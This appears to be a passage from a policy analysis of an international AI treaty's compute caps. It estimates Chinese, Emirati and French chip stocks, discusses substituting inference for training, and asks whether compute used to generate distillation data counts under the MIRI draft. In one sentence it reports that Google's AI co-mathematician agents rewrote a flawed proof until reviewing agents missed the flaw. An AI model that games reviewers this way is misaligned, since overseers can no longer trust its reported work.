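To replace the invented fleet with real ones, we need chip counts in a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI chip owners* converts each chip into H100-equivalents using its peak 8-bit operations per second. The worked example uses the H100's 16-bit speed, which is about half its 8-bit speed, so a state that serves its models in 8-bit arithmetic could in principle do up to twice as many tasks.

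**China.** ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of these are in China, of which 904,000 came from Chinese designers such as Huawei, 460,000 were imported legally and 452,000 were smuggled. The other million or so are in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. A foreign government could cut off that access, so a cautious planner would count only the chips in China.

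Other estimates are mostly lower than the full 2.8 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, or roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 5% of the world's compute by this measure, compared with over an eighth in ChinaTalk's estimate.

In the second part of ChinaTalk's estimate, Nick Corvino works from demand and also reaches 2.8 million, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he allows for idle chips twice. He estimates that China's inference keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents running at any moment. He divides by 55% to allow for idle time, then adds 128,000 for training, which gives a minimum of about 558,000 installed. He then divides this total by 20%, his guess at the share of all China's chips in use at any moment, although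 the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Dividing only the busy chips by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

**The United Arab Emirates.** The country's largest project is Stargate UAE, which the state-backed company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other partners. Its first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that this is enough power for about 1,400 servers holding 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's figures, rates a B200, a chip from the same generation, at about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, the first phase would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

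Nobody has confirmed that these chips are running. The UAE's ambassador to the United States said in May that a first batch had arrived (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August, the data-centre company Khazna expected to hand over capacity this year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

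The wider campus, intended to reach 5 gigawatts, 25 times the first tranche, is still only a plan. After Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March, the government began reworking the plan into a network of smaller, protected sites. Splitting clusters can reduce performance in large training runs, according to The National, while Ord notes that inference is easier to spread across locations. Dispersal would therefore hamper training in the UAE more than inference, though every new site needs its own power and cooling.

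**France.** The best-documented French cluster belongs to the AI company Mistral and is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* reports that it has 13,800 GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power, and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a cluster of that size as live. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, says that Mistral's first deployment runs 18,000 GB200 systems. The lower count equals about 34,500 H100-equivalents, and the higher count equals about 45,000.

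This is only one site, so it is a minimum for France. Mistral is adding a 10-megawatt inference centre at Les Ulis, according to W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026), and plans 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. Europe 2031 projects about 2 gigawatts for all of Europe by the end of 2026, most of it in the Nordic countries.

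The table applies the assumptions of the worked example to each stock. The column for hard tasks uses the million-fold budget.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Ordinary tasks a day, smaller model | Whole-fleet time for one hard task | Whole-fleet time for a 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, chips inside the country | 1.8 million | 1.8 billion | 2 minutes | 5 hours |
| UAE, first phase as planned | 250,000 | 250 million | 13 minutes | 1.5 days |
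| France, Mistral's main site | 34,500 | 34 million | 93 minutes | 11 days |

These are upper bounds, because they assume that a government could take over every chip, though most belong to companies with customers, and that all the chips could work on one model.

### Memory bandwidth

The assumption that chips reach 30% of their peak speed is generous for inference. To produce one token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. The 91-billion-parameter model takes up 183 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. At an H100's memory bandwidth of about 3.35 terabytes a second, reading the parameters once takes 55 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.2 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units of a chip that serves one request at a time are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

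Operators get around this by serving many requests together, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. Ignoring other delays, reaching 30% of peak takes about 90 simultaneous requests. But each request needs its own stored intermediate calculations, which grow with every token. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, a somewhat smaller model, they take about a third of a megabyte per token, or 47 gigabytes for a chain of 144,000 tokens. Eight H100s holding the 91-billion-parameter model would have room for about ten such chains at full length, or about 140 attempts of 10,000 tokens. A state would therefore use its chips more efficiently by running many short attempts than by running long chains of reasoning, provided it can recognise the correct answer. Newer designs that store less per token reduce the difference.

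ChinaTalk's demand estimate gives a rough check on the figure of 30% of peak. Corvino assumes that an H100-equivalent produces 0.8 million tokens an hour. For the 91-billion-parameter model, that would be only 4% of peak, and the fleet of 100,000 would complete about 13 million tasks a day instead of 99 million. Training is much less prone to such low utilization because it processes many tokens of existing text in parallel. If training ran at 30% of peak and inference at 4%, break-even in chip-hours would come at about 60 million tasks instead of 440 million.

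### Chips suited to serving but not training

Because inference depends heavily on memory, some chips are far better at serving models than at training them. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of faster chips. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but high memory bandwidth. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk also considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100 for serving, the stock inside China would rise from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents.

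Corvino adds that China needs its best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training, and that it may have plenty of inference capacity but still lack what it needs to train frontier models. Such a country would give up less under a training cap than one with large training clusters. It might even prefer an agreement that restricted what its rivals did with better hardware.

A fleet of H20-class chips would also worry inspectors less. Based on arithmetic throughput alone, 100,000 of them running at 30% of peak would need about 26 days for the forbidden 10^25 run, nearly seven times as long as 100,000 H100s. Negotiators could therefore allow states to expand serving capacity only with chips of this type. Each state would keep most of its ability to substitute inference for training but would find it harder to break the cap quickly.

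### How long one answer takes

More chips let a fleet answer more questions at once, but they do little to speed up one long chain of reasoning, because each token depends on the ones before it. On eight H100s, memory bandwidth limits the 91-billion-parameter model to about 147 tokens a second. At that speed, 144,000 tokens take 16 minutes, while the larger model would finish its 10,000 tokens in under four minutes. Spreading the model over more chips helps only until communication between them limits the speed.

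The million-fold budget is 316 billion tokens, which the same eight chips would need 68 years to generate as a single chain. A state can use that many tokens on one problem only by running millions of attempts in parallel. If each discovery must build on the last, most of the budget is useless, however many chips the state owns.

Ord also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He argues that a system may lose this advantage and become slower than a person if it needs 100 times more inference to reach a given level of ability. The delay would matter little for a mathematical proof that can wait a week, but a late answer may be worthless when defending a computer network.

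### Competition from civilian use

Most of a country's serving chips are already in use. The 237,000 H100-equivalents that Corvino thinks China keeps running include about 50,000 for businesses that use models through their own software, 30,000 for the recommendation systems of shopping and video apps, and 45,000 for a mix of uses including surveillance, industry and the military. He is least sure of the last figure. Setting aside 100,000 for government projects would take capacity equal to about two-fifths of the total.

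Cutting off the public would free little capacity. Corvino estimates that around 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents in total. Freeing much more would require restricting business use, at a higher economic cost.

A training cap would free some capacity. If it reduced the load on the 128,000 H100-equivalents China uses for training, the state could move them to inference without taking anything from current users, and they alone would exceed the fleet in the worked example. But civilian demand could absorb this capacity quickly. Corvino says the world's token use has been growing about fivefold a year. A year of growth at that rate would raise China's running inference to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which at 55% utilization would require more chips than ChinaTalk counts in the country.

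### A few hard tasks or a whole economy

Under Ord's rule, using 100 times more inference per task leaves 1% as many tasks, so the fleet in the worked example would drop from 449 million tasks a day to 4.5 million. A government that wanted a forbidden model's abilities in every school, hospital and company would need 100 times as many chips, or would have to accept nearly everyone using something weaker.

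The differences between states are clearer per person. At the smaller multiplier of 4.6, China's domestic chips could provide a little over one task per person per day. Mistral's main site could provide about one for every two people in France. The first phase in Abu Dhabi could provide more than 20 per resident, but the UAE intends much of its capacity for customers abroad.

Running a few hard tasks is much more feasible. The fleet of 100,000 could spend 5% of its time on million-fold tasks, completing two a day, and still handle 94 million ordinary ones. Villalobos and Atkinson expected this pattern, in which the most capable versions of a model exist but are too expensive to offer widely. The tasks best suited to this approach include some of the most dangerous, such as hacking. Ord also worries about a user who needs help with only a few steps towards a chemical or biological weapon.

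Small states could do this too. If the million-fold trade works at all, Mistral's one site could complete about 15 such tasks a day. China has far more chips, but that advantage matters much less when a government has only a dozen problems it badly wants to solve than when it aims to serve a population.

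## Using permitted inference to produce training data

Extra inference normally helps with one task, and the state has to run it again for the next. It could avoid this by saving its model's best answers and training the model on them, so that the model learns to give similar answers with less computation. Ord calls this inference during training. A treaty that caps training but not inference has to specify which of the two this counts as.

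In the earlier worked example, the state's 91-billion-parameter model generates 144,000 tokens per task, and its fleet completes 99 million tasks a day. If the model could be trained to reach the same answers in 10,000 tokens, the fleet would complete 1.4 billion a day, about three times as many as it would with the forbidden model. Producing the answers and training on them would take 10^23 FLOP in total, which would occupy the fleet for under an hour. The trained model would save that much compute after about 4 million tasks, or one more hour. Training would probably achieve only part of this gain, but at this volume even a small part would save as much compute within days as the whole process used.

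### How the loop works

1. The model spends far more inference than usual on each of many tasks, through long reasoning, repeated sampling or search.
2. A checker rejects the answers that fail and keeps the rest.
3. The developer trains the same model, or a new one of similar size, to produce the kept answers directly.
4. The improved model goes through the same steps again, starting from a higher level.

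The usual name is iterated distillation and amplification. Extra inference amplifies the model, and training distils the result into its parameters.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the historical example of using inference to produce training data. As Ord describes it, the program began as a network with random parameters that took a Go position and predicted the next move and the winner. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other, each using a tree search that ran the network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the result of each game. The trained network made the search stronger, which produced better games for the next round of training.

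Within 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to zero. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. These figures imply about 1,160 rounds of roughly 50 minutes each.

Even so, the network absorbed only part of what the search could do. Without search, the final network's Elo rating was 2,130 points lower. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 200,000. A state that ran such a loop successfully would get a better model but might still want heavy inference for its hardest problems.

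### Why the checker matters more in a loop

Every game of Go ends with a winner under fixed rules, so AlphaGo Zero never trained on a wrong result. Proof checkers and good program tests are almost as reliable. Ord suggests that developers could use reasoning models to write many proofs and programs, test them and add the best to the training data.

If the test accepts some wrong answers, training on the accepted answers teaches the model to make those errors. Suppose a model answers 10% of problems correctly, 1% wrongly in a way that the test accepts, and 89% wrongly in a way that the test rejects. Of the accepted answers, 91% are correct and 9% are wrong. A model that learned to reproduce this mixture would still give 9% wrong answers after any number of further rounds, because the test would accept all of its answers. The share of wrong answers could grow if a flawed shortcut that passes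 the test is easier to learn than the sound method.

For subjects without exact tests, Ord thinks it may be possible to generate many essays, edit them heavily, and keep those that score best for originality, insight and accuracy. Either people, who are slow, or another model would have to do the scoring. Google's AI co-mathematician shows the danger of using a model, since its agents sometimes rewrote a flawed proof until the reviewing agents no longer noticed the flaw. A model trained on such proofs would learn to write flawed proofs that pass review.

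The model also learns nothing directly from problems it never solves, so the loop can extend its abilities only if training on solved problems helps it with harder ones. This happened in Go for over a thousand rounds. We should expect it to be less dependable in language tasks, where different kinds of problems may have little in common.

### Evidence from language models

Ord begins with a simpler use of generated data, relieving a shortage of good text. The internet holds about 30 times as much unused text as GPT-4 was pretrained on, yet court documents show that Meta trained on pirated books because it could not otherwise reach GPT-4's level. He infers that quality is scarcer than quantity. A FLOP cap limits training compute but not data quality, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better data make models more capable at the same training compute.

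He is much less sure about the repeated loop. He cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3, which would be one iteration of the loop. Further iterations might bring rapidly diminishing gains, require ever larger models, take too long, or need years of engineering. The loop might also work only in mathematics and programming. In October 2025 he noted, as evidence against the idea, that no laboratory had visibly made it work for language models.

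Reinforcement learning (RL) closely resembles the loop because it also trains a model on its own scored attempts, so the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found in RL are some guide to what to expect from the loop. A state running the loop under a treaty might reach such a ceiling and have no approved recipe for raising it.

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in data on released models. He found that model size relative to what the Chinchilla rule recommends has fallen by about 42% a year, halving roughly every 15 months. Developers also train models on more tokens than the rule suggests. Smaller models make it cheaper to generate long reasoning for training, and he estimates that the cost of running a set of tests falls 73-fold a year. He concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, but concedes that he cannot tell from his data whether any company runs it.

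This evidence is weak, even for circumstantial evidence. A company with millions of customers would want small, cheap models whether or not it used them to generate data. The falling costs are also for reaching a fixed score. The loop needs answers better than the model's usual ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found that record performance was getting more expensive.

Shrinking the model may also work against the loop. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate by de Vries that models have a critical size at about 30% of the Chinchilla recommendation, and a finding by Huang and colleagues that models below some size cannot learn rare, complex tasks from any amount of data. A state would most want to distil compute-intensive answers for those tasks. He also cites Sardana and colleagues, who trained models on 10,000 tokens per parameter without harming the loss. At fixed training compute, that ratio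 implies a model about 5% of the Chinchilla size, so the limit is far from settled.

A direct test would measure the model after each of several rounds, on new problems and with a fixed token budget. It would then compare the gain with what the same total compute could have achieved through ordinary training or more inference on each task. Neither Ord nor Ruiloba Portilla reports such a measurement for language models, so any figure for what a state would gain from a second or tenth round is a guess.

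### Whether the draft treaty counts generated data

Generating data counts toward the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP only if it is part of a training run. Scher and colleagues define training in terms of changes to a model's parameters, and give reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play" as examples. On the natural reading, AlphaGo Zero's games would count, because they were part of a continuous process that kept changing the network.

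The definition is harder to apply when a developer first generates a file of answers and later trains on it. Generating the file changes no parameters, so it looks like inference, but the developer does it only to change them later. The definition doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate the file counts toward the total.

Another definition in the draft lists "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, but excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. *Article II*, the version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, has the same wording. The definition thus treats data generation as part of model development, but gives no rule for adding up FLOP.

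We can calculate what each reading would allow. Let L be the limit, N the number of parameters, and g the number of tokens the model generates for each token that the developer keeps. At 6N FLOP per token for training and 2N for generation, the amount of text the model can train on is

L / 6N if only training counts, and

L / (6N + 2N × g) if generation counts too.

The table applies this to the 91-billion-parameter model, which generates its own data.

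| Tokens generated per token kept | Trained text if only training counts | Trained text if generation counts | Compute to generate data for the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 billion tokens | 137 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10 | 183 billion tokens | 42 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 100 | 183 billion tokens | 5.3 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 183 billion tokens | 0.5 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

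A model with 9 billion parameters could train on about ten times as much text in every case. The choice of interpretation hardly matters when the developer keeps most of the model's output, but it matters a great deal when the kept answers come from heavy sampling or search, which is when they are most useful for training.

If only training counts toward the limit, a developer who keeps one in every hundred generated tokens could use 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data for a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP. That is more than three times what the draft allows for training a new model, and the fleet in the worked example would take about 31 hours to do it. Scher and colleagues say the limit is meant to prevent "large modifications" to older models, so a court or council that interpreted the text by its purpose would have good reason to count the compute used to generate the data.

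To count the inference used to produce training data, inspectors would need records of the answers that the developer discarded, and negotiators would have to decide how to treat answers that a model first wrote for ordinary users.

They would also have to decide whether successive rounds count as one run. The word "iterative" in the definition suggests that the rounds do. If so, and if generation counts, a developer who keeps one generated token in a hundred could train on about 530,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each across all rounds. That is about 460 answers per round if there are as many rounds as AlphaGo Zero had.

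Besides the FLOP limit, the draft requires inspectors to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and it lets the technical body order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities. MIRI expects the list of approved techniques to include algorithms that predate the agreement and exclude later ones, so a data-generation loop in common use at signing might qualify. Inspectors could still object to a run whose data took far more compute to generate than the training itself used, but a written rule for counting that compute would give both sides a clearer idea of what to expect.

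### Proposals for counting data and inference

Few published proposals address the use of permitted inference to produce training data. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four include thresholds, and only the MIRI draft strictly limits post-training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether thresholds should include post-training and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining once made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so leaving out the rest mattered little. Developers now also rely on distillation, generated data and reasoning training, which current rules often leave out.

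*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes the broadest counting rule. It would add up the compute used to train the original model, fine-tune it, and prepare the fine-tuning data. If a model learned from a larger one's answers, the larger model's training would count as well. This closes the gap in the MIRI draft's definition, but the proposed limit is 10^27 FLOP. If one in a hundred generated tokens is kept, that limit would leave room for about 53 trillion training tokens from the 91-billion-parameter model, 10,000 times as many as the MIRI draft would allow if its limit covers generation.

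Combining Aguirre's counting rule with the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 would forbid any new model, however small, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, because DeepSeek-R1's own training exceeded the cap. This combination would also be hard to enforce, since text written by older models is already all over the internet.

Aguirre also proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model. This caps the rate of computation but not the total. Generating the data in the example above, which requires 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would take about nine hours at the permitted rate.

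In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found that neither the EU AI Act nor the American executive order, which has since lapsed, accounts for inference compute or makes clear how to treat a model built from another that is itself below the threshold. Ord is more confident that compute used to generate training data counts under the EU Act. Both sources agree that inference for ordinary users does not count.

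| Technique | What Pistillo and Villalobos recommend |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it in the United States once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model, for instance through distillation | Assume a saving of up to about 10 times |
| Enlarging a trained model | Assume a saving of 20% to 76% |
| Heavy inference | Treat 2 to 3 OOM more inference as about 2 OOM of training, and 5 to 6 OOM as 3 to 4 OOM in mathematics and programming |

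The 15% threshold comes from an estimate that fine-tuning improves performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. This threshold seems too high for reasoning models. According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took only 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so the rule would not have covered it. The MIRI draft's fixed limit is stricter than the 15% rule for any model trained with more than about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

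The conversion rates for inference repeat those in Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 analysis, so they are not new evidence. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their savings estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. A regulator would also have to choose which user's inference to count, which is the difficulty Ord raised about combined thresholds.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, leaves the threshold alone and regulates how companies deploy models. He identifies three gaps in present rules and proposes a reform for each:

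- **Threshold decoupling.** A model below the training threshold can reach frontier performance through longer inference. Providers should declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model, and auditors should check this against the provider's technical specifications and logs.
- **Evaluation staleness.** A safety test with a small budget can miss what the model does with a larger one. Evaluators should test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget available to users.
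- **Reasoning opacity.** Companies can hide a model's reasoning, and even visible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In high-risk uses, companies should record it in full and show it to auditors on request.

The second reform has the best support, because AISI's results changed substantially with the token budget. The first is weaker because a limit on one call doesn't limit repeated sampling, and Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls on a single task. His main example, that DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, doesn't isolate the effect of inference, since both models reason at length.

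He acknowledges that his declarations suit companies that serve models on their own machines. For open-weight models he relies instead on disclosure in the model's documentation, which would not restrain a state running a downloaded copy. His reforms do not cover distillation, where a small model acquires a larger one's abilities and needs no unusual inference afterwards. He would leave distillation to rules requiring developers to disclose where their training data came from.

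### The case for lower thresholds

A regulator who cannot count inference precisely could instead set the training limits low enough to leave a margin for it. MIRI lists uncertainty about the effects of post-training and inference among the weaknesses of FLOP limits, and it recommends keeping new models below today's frontier as a precaution. It does not present its thresholds as a correction for inference in particular.

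MIRI concedes that a threshold set too low would deny the world a great deal of value, and that higher thresholds are easier to monitor. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. A reader replying to MIRI's post on the forum LessWrong argued that if 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, enforcement at that level would be impractical and planners should look for an approach that does not depend on it.

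Lowering the post-training limit is also a poorly targeted way to restrict the data loop. A tenfold cut would reduce the permitted training text tenfold, including for harmless fine-tuning, and would still leave data generation unlimited if only training counts toward the limit. Keeping the limit at 10^23 and counting generation toward it would reduce the text by a factor of 34 for a developer who keeps one generated token in a hundred, but by only a quarter for one who keeps them all.
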